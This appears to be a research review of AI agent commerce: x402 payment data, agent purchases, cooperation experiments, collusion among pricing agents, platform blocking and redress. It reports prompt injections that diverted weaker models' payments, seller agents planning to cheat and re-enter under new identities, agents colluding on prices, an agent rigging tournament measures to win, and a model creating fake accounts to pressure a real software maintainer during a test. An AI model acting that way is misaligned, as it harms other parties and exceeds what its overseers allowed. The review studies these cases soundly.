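Suppose a translator funds 100 wallets with $20 each, uses every wallet to buy a translation from itself, and moves the $2,000 back to where it started. The blockchain shows 100 sales, all classed as fictitious. If one wallet also pays an unrelated dictionary service a cent, the group is no longer closed, and the 100 sales are classed as internal instead. The fictitious class is therefore a conservative minimum for fake sales.

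| Class | Payments | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Three wallets made nearly all of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27.1 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal group had 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. That recipient returned 98% of the money to the original funder, so the net cost of these payments was only $6,917.

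Internal payments can have a legitimate purpose. A platform that holds its customers' money might move it between its own wallets whenever a customer buys something. Ling and colleagues compare this to a payment processor's internal ledger, which nobody would count as sales. They also tested how much their results depend on weak evidence. If every group with only one sign of common control is assumed not to be under common control, the fictitious and internal classes together fall from 85% of payments to 72%.

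### Between $188,000 and $20.3 million

Ling and colleagues could not say how much of the $44.1 million came from independent buyers, so they gave a range. The upper bound is $20.3 million, which covers all the payments they had not shown to be fictitious (the internal and unattributed classes). It includes the internal class because real customers may be behind some of those payments.

The low end of the range is much lower because most of the unattributed money went to recipients nobody can identify. Only $187,861 of the $12.8 million reached a service listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue. The remaining $12.6 million went to addresses that could be private services or personal wallets. Averaged over 280 days, the range is about $670 to $72,000 a day.

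The true value could be below the lower figure, since a seller could have paid itself from a wallet that the method failed to link to it. A further test suggests that the unattributed class contains more manufactured traffic. Seven people labelled a sample of payers by their behaviour, and a statistical model trained on those labels classed 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. The 88% is a share of payers, not of the money they spent, and the labellers may have mistaken busy but honest agents for fakes.

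Some of the demand also appears to be real. Among payers of catalogued services, those that belonged to no known group were much more active at some hours of the day than at others, as one would expect if people were behind them. Payers in the fictitious class were almost equally active at all hours.

The catalogue gives another view of how little selling took place:

1. In June 2026 it had 25,163 listings for services that accepted payment on Base. Two sellers had produced 77% of them from templates, and earned about $2,234 between them.
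2. The listings led to just 811 different recipients.
3. Of these, 624 had received at least one payment.
4. Only 249 had earned $10 or more, and 97 had earned $100 or more.

The median among the 624 was $3.96, so a single $20 sale would have been well above it. Many of the services had also stopped working. Ling and colleagues sent a request to each of the 910 web hosts in the listings, and only 474 replied with a demand for payment.

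The incentives explain much of the gap between the payment count and these earnings. Public rankings sort x402 services by number of transactions, and facilitators pay the blockchain fees, so a service can raise its rank with false payments without paying those fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments could have been reproduced for about $356,000 in fees, and a more careful sample lowered the estimate to $143,000. The busiest months also had fewer participants. In October 2025, 175,234 wallets made an average of 23 payments each, while in December, 46,791 wallets made an average of 920. The largest lasting fall in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day Coinbase introduced a fee per payment. The fee may not be the only cause, since some of the biggest groups were winding down that month, but the timing fits the theory that even a small cost discourages false records.

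Payments on x402 mostly ran from a group of wallets to a single recipient, and among the 40 largest recipients, a typical pair had no payers in common. Ordinary billing can produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove fraud. But a reputation system is most useful where buyers move between sellers, which they rarely did on x402.

All of this predates the opening of x402's foundation in July 2026, and use may have improved since.

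### Purchases through cards and company platforms

Muse, Meta's personal agent, probably handled more independent commerce in six weeks than x402 did on Base in nine months. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the Muse figures that Zuckerberg gave on an earnings call on 21 October. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent since 8 September, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits.

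Zuckerberg did not say how many purchases there were. At $200 each, about 101,000 purchases, or one each from 1% of users, would match the $20.3 million at the top of the range for x402, and 940 would match the bottom. These are the company's own figures, given to investors, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the comparison.

The card networks have said more about who can take part in agent payments than about how many purchases agents make. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) collects the European announcements. Visa reported in July that agents had made live purchases with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, including lastminute.com. Mastercard said that all its European issuers could now handle Agent Pay, and it worked with Danske Bank to complete Denmark's first payment made entirely by an AI agent. An issuer that can handle such payments may not have processed any,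 and a country's first payment is a demonstration. These figures belong near the top of the earlier table, with the endorsements.

Evidence from merchants' websites also suggests that agents mostly shop where people do. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) studied merchants that two large payment processors name as clients. They looked for a profile in the Universal Commerce Protocol, one of the new checkout standards, and found one on 28 of the 429 sites they could check. Of those 28 profiles, 21 pointed to shops on a single hosting platform. They also note that when one large AI assistant scaled back its built-in checkout in March 2026, it sent buyers back to the merchants' own checkouts.

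Most real agent commerce, measured by value, seems to run on older institutions: known shops, payment processors, card networks and consumer law. The new protocols may handle these transactions eventually. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to stop navigating sites "like a human", though she thinks businesses will adopt the Personal Agent Protocol unevenly. Even if they do adopt it, Stripe and the card issuers could keep handling payments and disputes.

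Older institutions fit some purchases much better than others. A card dispute that costs a merchant about $129 may be tolerable for a $200 purchase, but it makes no sense for one of 32 cents. The $20 translation falls awkwardly between the two. x402 faces the least competition from cards in very small payments between programs, where a low total value would not by itself mean failure. Muse's figures describe people's agents buying from shops, so they provide little evidence of how often agents of different principals hire each other.

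The older institutions don't automatically give an agent good evidence for a dispute either. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked whether the websites of 330 online merchants gave enough information to work out the full price of an item delivered to New York. Using their rules, they could determine the price at only 18. At most of the others, the tax was missing. The count of 18 is probably too low, since an audit found that the rules often failed terms that a page did state. They also studied four large merchants in detail and saw no signed offer at any of them before the point of purchase. An agent deciding whether to buy there had only its own record of what the merchant had promised.

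## Experiments on which institutions make AI agents cooperate

Unlike records of use, experiments can show how agents would behave under institutions that few of them have yet, because researchers can give the same agents a contract in one game and a reputation record in the next. In most of these experiments, agents cooperated more when something bound them to a deal than when they only knew the other side's past behavior.

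### CoopEval's games and treatments

The widest comparison is CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every possible match-up three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts left out the games' names and gave the moves neutral labels, which made it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer.

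The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of 0 to 3 used earlier. In the public goods game, three agents each decide whether to put a point into a pot, which grows by half before they divide it equally. A contributor gets back only half of its point, so each agent does best by letting the others contribute. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers choose prices between $2 and $5, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand more money to a partner, who multiplies it and chooses whether to share the proceeds. Of the four games, this one is closest to paying a translator in advance.

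The models played each game without any mechanism, and then with each of these:

- Repetition: an agent keeps the same partner, with a probability of 0.8 that another round follows, and sees the last three rounds.
- Reputation: partners change at random every round, and an agent sees its new partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, it also sees how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
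- Mediator: every agent proposes a plan for a mediator, the agents vote, and each decides whether to delegate its move to the winner.
- Contract: every agent proposes payments that depend on the moves, the agents vote, and the winning contract takes effect if they all accept it.

In the results below, 0 is the payoff if everybody cheats and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates fully. The columns for single games show raw payoffs converted to the same scale as the published averages.

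| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
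| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o cheated nearly all the time. Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The ranking also depended on the game, and in the trust game repetition did better than both contracts and mediators.

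The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to models that earn more. It starts with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of those that do better than average. With no mechanism, this drives out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and the score falls to almost nothing. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that cooperate with each other take over. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, because the simulation needs a payoff for each pairing of models, and under reputation partners change every round. The near-perfect scores apply only to competition among these six models, since users in the simulation could not bring in an agent built to exploit the others.

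A high total payoff can hide a poor result for one agent. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In the public goods game, Claude earned less on average than it would have if everyone had cheated, though its results there varied widely. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), in which agents bargained over their own contracts, also found poor results when the two sides were in unequal positions, as a buyer and a translator usually are.

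Agents can also gain an advantage by writing the rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which competing agents set up a performance tournament. One agent chose measures that favoured itself and won, and the losers stood down.

### Why more reputation information did not help

The fuller record lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. In theory, it should have worked better, because it helps an agent tell a cheat from an agent that was punishing one.

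The models may have handled long histories badly. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation worked better when agents saw fewer past rounds. It also worked better when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what theory implies.

The models also gave each other little reason to build a good record. They cheated 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just cheated, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In Friedman and Resnick's model, by contrast, newcomers get worse treatment than veterans. If buyers in a market behaved like the models in CoopEval, even an honest seller might want a new name. Timing may explain part of the effect, though, because players lacked a record only in the first round, and cooperation may have declined afterwards.

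CoopEval's theorem treats the four mechanisms alike, but for reputation it assumes an unlimited history, while the models saw only three rounds. Under reputation, an agent also has to guess whether the others will cooperate. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58% of the models' written reasoning under this mechanism, more than under any other. A good contract removes most of that guesswork once the agents have accepted it.

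The design probably also made reputation look weaker than it would be in a real market, because agents could not refuse a partner. An agent could respond to a partner's bad record only by cheating as well, whereas a company looking for a translator can read the ratings and hire someone else.

Written comments may also work better than lists of past moves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents write open-ended judgements of each other, which can include context that a score leaves out. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that such gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read it before acting.

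### Binding terms and newer models

Contracts affect newer models strongly too, but only if the terms are binding. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as buyers and sellers. In the game, the seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product to one buyer. This raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but adds no value for anyone else. The buyer may then offer almost nothing, because the seller has already spent the money.

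The table compares the agents with people who had played the same kind of game for money in an earlier laboratory study.

| Terms agreed beforehand | Pairs of people in which the seller invested | Pairs of agents in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None; the buyer names a price afterwards | 41.5% | 0% |
| A non-binding reference price of $15,000 | Not tested | 0% |
| A sale at $15,000 whether or not the seller invests | 23.4% | 0%; the buyers refused to sign |
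| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or make a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |

People invested more when the buyer had an option to buy at $15,000 than when there was no contract, even if the buyer could ignore the option and make a new offer. The agents treated an option the buyer could ignore as worthless. Removing the instruction to maximise profit changed almost nothing. When the researchers asked new buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted product if they held an option they could ignore, none offered more than $1,000.

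In this game the models did almost exactly what theory predicts, but in CoopEval's reputation games they fell far short of what theory allows. This is probably because this game ends after a few moves, so an agent can work out its best choice by reasoning backwards from the end. In the reputation games, the best choice depends on what strangers will do many rounds later, which an agent cannot calculate.

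For agents like these, a price mentioned in an A2A message would be no protection unless someone could enforce it. But Yao and colleagues tested single encounters, so a buyer could make an insulting offer without losing future business.

### Mechanisms in simulated markets

In larger markets, a contract's details can matter as much as whether there is one. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents run by DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one good and needed the other two. In any trade, an agent could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. The researchers added 16 saboteurs in stages, all programmed to cheat every time.

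| Mechanism | How it worked | Honest agents' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carries out a trade for both sides if both delegate | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents see reputation scores and can drop or add trading partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Warns, fines and then suspends agents that cheat often | 1,288 |
| Talk only | Agents exchange messages and remember past partners | 1,209 |
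| Contract | Two agents sign terms with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | Everyone sees a running score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim pays a fee to file a complaint | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent pays to reduce another's gains | 685 |

Contracts did much worse here than in CoopEval, where one vote settled the terms for a whole game. In this experiment, the agents had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each trade. With contracts, they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Mediation took one step and was free, but a real mediator would probably charge, and even a small fee could deter many users on a $20 job.

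The reputation scores fell too slowly when agents cheated. Every agent started with a score of 1, and each act of cheating cut its current score by only a tenth, so a saboteur that cheated three times in a row still had 0.73. Reputation worked better when agents could also change partners, which supports the suspicion that CoopEval understates how well reputation can work.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small differences are weak evidence. In a later test, they told the saboteurs to do as much damage as they could, yet the honest agents' gain rose by 14%. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs added useful trade, but the rise could also have been chance. If chance can change the total that much, it could also explain the 7% and 9% shortfalls for contracts and reputation, though the mediator's 29% lead is more convincing.

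Reputation combined with a deposit did well in a market where buyers could not see quality before paying. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. In one version of the market, buyers had only ratings. In the other, a seller could also back a claim with an $8 deposit, which it lost if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and was right. With a deposit at stake, cheating earns less than honestly selling high-quality products if buyers challenge more than a quarter of the fakes.

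Fake sales fell from about 13% of all sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers were better off. The sellers' answers to questions in the ratings-only market suggest why ratings alone had failed. Every seller showed an intention to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. These are stated intentions, and the questions themselves may have prompted them.

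The deposit was less useful in a price war, where fakes were about as common with it as without it. When sellers could talk to each other and were under financial pressure, they made fewer than ten fake sales per run even without deposits, compared with about 46 in the original ratings-only market. Lei and colleagues don't say why, but something about the conversation seems to have reduced cheating more than the deposits did.

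### How the results apply to the standards

Open standards supply more of the institutions that worked less well in these experiments than of those that worked better. ERC-8004 offers identities and ratings, but A2A has no binding promises, and escrow is optional in x402. If CoopEval's ranking held in real commerce, the standards would be missing the institutions that help most. This is an inference, since none of these experiments ran on the protocols themselves.

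CoopEval differs from real markets in ways that could weaken or strengthen this conclusion. It enforces every contract perfectly and at no cost, and it always detects cheating. A contract would work less well for a translation that nobody at the company can read. But CoopEval's reputation records are also accurate, while most ERC-8004 ratings have no payment behind them, so reputation may be even less effective in practice. Buyers' freedom to choose sellers makes reputation more effective. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that binding terms still matter to newer models, though they did not test reputation.

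There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that preventing cheating worked better than leaving victims to punish it. In the barter market, the court and private punishment came last because honest agents had to pay to use them. *Guardrails Between Agents* also cites an experiment in which reasoning models often avoided joining an institution that punished free riders. The x402 escrow scheme takes the preventive approach, provided that a competent arbiter releases the money.

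### Fast offers and false claims

An agent also has to choose a good partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer might want a particular dish from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay, but the market had no reviews or refunds.

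When the search tool returned the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with ordinary search. Customers' gains also fell when the list grew from three results to a hundred, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

One cause may be that agents rarely waited. Depending on the model, they chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a business a 10 to 30 times advantage, although it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. Their test of search result order had used identical businesses. If the offers in this test were also identical, agents lost nothing by taking the first one. But in a real market, they could choose a translator with a fast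 server over a better and cheaper one.

Later work suggests the problem extends beyond buyers and those models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a trading game also influenced agents on the opposite side, which had no need to match it. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, ignored the others, and captured 1.5% of the possible gain. After training, the seller tested all its buyers before choosing one and captured 85%.

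A rule such as the bidding deadline in Smith's contract net could help without retraining. A2A has no standard step for setting a deadline, so each buyer's agent has to decide how long to wait for bids.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had never won or invented satisfied customers. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or inserted a prompt injection telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 did almost as well. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injections often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Better models reduce the need for some protections, but a customer with a weaker agent would still need them. No model can tell from a description alone whether a plausible award is real, but a certificate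 from a trusted issuer would settle that.

### A marketplace among colleagues

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025, with a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. No person approved any deal before it closed, and the agents had no fixed protocol for negotiating.

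This shows that agents can agree on terms in ordinary language, at prices close to that of the $20 translation. It provides little evidence about cheating, because the buyers and sellers were coworkers, their employer ran the market, and each could inspect the goods at handover. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially adversarial.

The trial is more informative about agents of unequal ability. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and Opus earned $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals just as fair as other participants did.

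This is relevant to the 2020 agenda's hope that better cooperation would benefit everyone if the gains were widely shared. Two agents can both accept a contract that favours whoever could afford the better negotiator, and a reputation system won't reveal the imbalance if the side with the worse deal leaves a good review.

### Collusion

Some of the cooperation in CoopEval could be illegal between real companies, because the Traveller's Dilemma rewards sellers for keeping prices high. A quarter of each average score measures how well sellers avoid competing. Contracts and mediators kept prices high, with scores of 0.71 and 0.67, while reputation mostly failed to. Contracts can make a translator deliver, but they could also help two translators fix their prices, so an open standard for contracts between agents would need a way to tell these uses apart.

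Agents can also reach high prices without any such tool. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the experiment that prompted much of this research, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each saw the recent prices and profits and kept notes for itself. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). The survey also covers a simulated auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other and less when a regulator was watching. A2A would give rivals' agents a channel for such messages.

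The effect depends heavily on the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that valued future profits kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure was 36% with three agents but only 3% with five, and mixing in a different kind of pricing algorithm prevented lasting coordination. A market with many translators using different software may therefore be fairly safe. But *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically tuning the agents' instructions made collusion more stable, and that the effect carried over to markets the agents had not seen before.

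Agents enforce a cartel by punishing members that cut their prices, so high prices alone don't prove enforcement. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for this punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Of nine pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, only one, based on GPT-5.2, punished the cut. Others kept their prices high through fixed habits, such as anchoring on the size of the numbers in the prompt.

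Tran and Yu trained small models against a rival that kept undercutting them, and the models learned to match its cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the resulting agent could keep each other's prices high through the threat of retaliation, though only large cuts drew enough retaliation to be unprofitable. These agents earned the same profits as others that never retaliated, so a regulator could not have told them apart from profits alone. Reading the agents' reasoning would not have been enough either, since most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

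## Cases and expert assessments of exclusion, harm and redress

Every agent in these experiments was in the market from the start. Outside the laboratory, a website's owner can turn an agent away, as Amazon did to Muse, Meta's personal agent, within two weeks of its launch in September 2026.

### Amazon and Muse

Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reported that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from the assistant, then blocked the assistant over security, privacy and transparency concerns. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Almost a year earlier, Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) found that Amazon was blocking the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live pages for a user. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell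 through AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be "the front door" and would fight for a long time to keep that position.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. People who visit the shop see advertisements and suggestions for other products, which an agent can skip by going straight to the item it is looking for. Neely warns businesses that agents comparing offers in seconds could weaken brands and customer loyalty, leaving a shop to fulfil orders while another company controls the relationship with the customer.

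Amazon's own agent has meanwhile bought from businesses that had not agreed to take part. In Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, describes a flurry of orders from anonymous Amazon addresses around Christmas 2025. An experimental AI tool had copied her listings and was buying on behalf of Amazon's customers. Burzio was glad of the sales until people began to complain, because some listings were inaccurate.

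Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) sixteen days after Bishop's report, but the timing doesn't show that the block prompted it. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) listed eight companies as its developers, and Amazon was not among them. Companies can still refuse agents under Poppy. Its official site describes a range of access that starts at "Blocked" and says companies can choose which personal agents to allow. The protocol doesn't require a company to give a reason for refusing an agent or to hear an appeal.

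Poppy's intermediate levels of access may still lead to fewer refusals. According to PyTorchKR, Turkish Airlines, an early adopter, lets an agent look up fares and find a booking from its reference number and surname, but requires the traveller's approval before the agent pays for an upgrade. Mercury, another early adopter, accepts requests to transfer money and then applies the account's usual approval rules. These companies wanted agents as customers, but a shop that sees agents as competitors can publish a Poppy file that admits only those it favours, or publish no file.

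### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's earlier dispute, with the AI company Perplexity, tested whether the law would support a website's refusal to admit an agent. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to stay off its website before Comet's release and again afterwards. The dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a line of text that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent.

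Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained there, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising. Perplexity appealed, and the order never took lasting effect.

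On 4 August three judges of a federal appeals court threw the order out. Their reasoning, in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), depends on how the browser works:

1. The hacking law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation. That word covers people and companies, so the Assistant, which is a tool, can't break the law itself.
2. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser there exchanges data with Amazon. The Assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.
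3. The user is therefore the one who enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.
4. Because this is mainly a criminal law, courts read any ambiguity against liability. On Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers could have faced charges for helping Perplexity break in.

Amazon had a reasonable argument on the second and third points. It said that once the Assistant has a task, it acts on its own under instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. In a 2016 case, the same appeals court had held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook on behalf of its users after Facebook told it to stop. The judges in the Perplexity case replied that the court had assumed in the earlier case, without examining the question, that the company entered Facebook's computers. The district judge had also called the Perplexity case close.

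The judges were unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon feared that the Assistant might pick a worse price or delivery option, but the judges doubted that customers would blame Amazon for an agent they had chosen. Only one of the security risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. We can infer little about Muse from this, since it may have different flaws. But it suggests that a platform asked to justify a block in court would need better evidence than a general worry about security.

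Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its decision against Amazon in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to the district court, where it continues.

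### Who may refuse an agent

The judges removed one legal threat against the maker of an agent, but they didn't order Amazon to let the agent in. MediaPost describes the decision as allowing Perplexity to shop on Amazon, which wrongly suggests a right of entry. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon can presumably also keep trying to detect and block agents, and Muse was blocked six weeks after the decision.

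There is little other law on the question. *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑* (杨, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, calls the Ninth Circuit's ruling the first federal appeals decision on whether agents may enter a platform for their users. It says no country has specific rules on which platforms may block an agent, on what objective grounds, or under whose supervision. Civil liberties groups had opposed Amazon's reading of the hacking law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, and associations of retailers and airlines also filed briefs, which suggests that other businesses expect the same problem.

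A ban on all refusals would be a bad answer, because refusing to deal with a cheat is one of the few sanctions that strangers can apply without a court. The officials of the Champagne fairs relied on it. A merchant also has to be able to stop an agent testing stolen card numbers. But a merchant can give the same explanation for excluding a rival's agent as for excluding a dangerous one. An outside reviewer could start by asking whether the merchant applies its security rules to its own agent.

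Exclusion matters more for small deals than for large ones. If a translation marketplace turns away the company's agent, an employee can still place the order. But the company gains only $10 from the $20 translation, and twenty minutes of work by an employee who costs $30 an hour would cancel that gain, so the company would have no reason to buy.

Open standards don't prevent this kind of exclusion, although they make it easier for a newcomer to meet the technical conditions for entry. Dina notes that Stripe and Shopify back both Poppy and a rival protocol run by Visa, and large firms can afford to support several. Neely suggests that businesses ask whether an uncertified agent, or one that pays by a different method, could still reach them. For a small developer, whether an agent is worth building may depend on the answer. The 2020 agenda's hopeful hypothesis depends on many people sharing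 in the gains from cooperation, but each large platform now decides for itself who can share in them.

### When an agent does harm

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that an Anthropic model made fake accounts during a test to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted.

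Identity rules could have made the pressure less effective. If the site had allowed each person or organisation only one trusted pseudonym, as Friedman and Resnick proposed, the maintainer would have known that the accounts didn't belong to separate people. If the accounts had been linked to the institute, the maintainer would also have known whom to contact, and the institute had good reason to stop its own test.

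Identity binding could not have made the model behave well. An agent with one properly registered account can still send bad code or bully someone. The threat of being traced gives a principal a reason to control its agent, but here the principal was running a test and the agent went further than the test required. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to number plates, which connect a car to a driver. Plates help after an accident and may lead careful drivers to slow down, but they can't stop a car.

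In October 2025, the security company GoPlus reported that more than 200 users of 402bridge, a service built around x402, one of the new payment protocols, had lost about $17,700 in stablecoins. The fault was in the service, not in x402. But x402 payments are final, so the protocol gave the victims no way to get their money back. The average loss was under $90, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

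Burzio's case involved a subtler harm and no open protocol. Burzio had made no agreement with the agent's operator, but Burzio's business received the complaints. A reputation system could have made this worse, since an angry customer might have left a bad review under the stationer's name.

### What a victim can do

Incident reporting and rollbacks are among the least developed parts of agent infrastructure. How much that matters depends on what went wrong. In the translation deal, the possibilities are roughly these:

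| What goes wrong | Who could reverse it | Who bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| The seller takes the $20 and sends nothing | A bank, after a card payment; whoever controls the escrow, if there is one; otherwise only the seller | The company |
| The company's agent orders the wrong translation but stays within its limits | The seller, if it accepts cancellations | The company |
| The company falsely disputes a good translation | The card network, if the seller contests the claim and wins | The seller |
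| The seller leaks the unreleased manual | Nobody | The company |
| A customer gets hurt following a mistranslated instruction | Nobody | The customer |

Incident reporting is technically the simplest tool, since it requires a way for an agent or a person to send an account of the harm to somebody who can act on it. Poppy 1.0 expanded the ways businesses can guide agents and receive feedback from them, according to PyTorchKR. That could help a hotel fix a broken booking form, but it is a poor channel for reporting fraud because the complaint goes to the business it is about. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports about AI in general, mostly from the news, which won't cover a $20 theft. There seems to be no shared place, run by somebody who doesn't earn fees from translators, where the translator's second victim could learn about the first.

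Rollback is easiest inside one organisation, because nobody outside has to agree to it. Chan and colleagues imagine a company run largely by agents, where managers can undo a mistaken change to pay or internal data. They add that deciding *when* to undo something is a separate problem from being able to undo it. Between organisations, deciding is usually the harder problem, because the other side has done work or spent money in the meantime.

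Poppy deals with this by warning people beforehand. In the example file that PyTorchKR reproduces from version 1.0, the business describes what each permission lets an agent do and marks permission to change orders as "irreversible". A careful agent can then check with its user before acting. The user can also revoke the agent's access later, which prevents a second mistake but doesn't undo the first. Oversight and rollback therefore partly substitute for each other, and when an action can't be reversed, as with a leaked manual, all the protection has to come before it.

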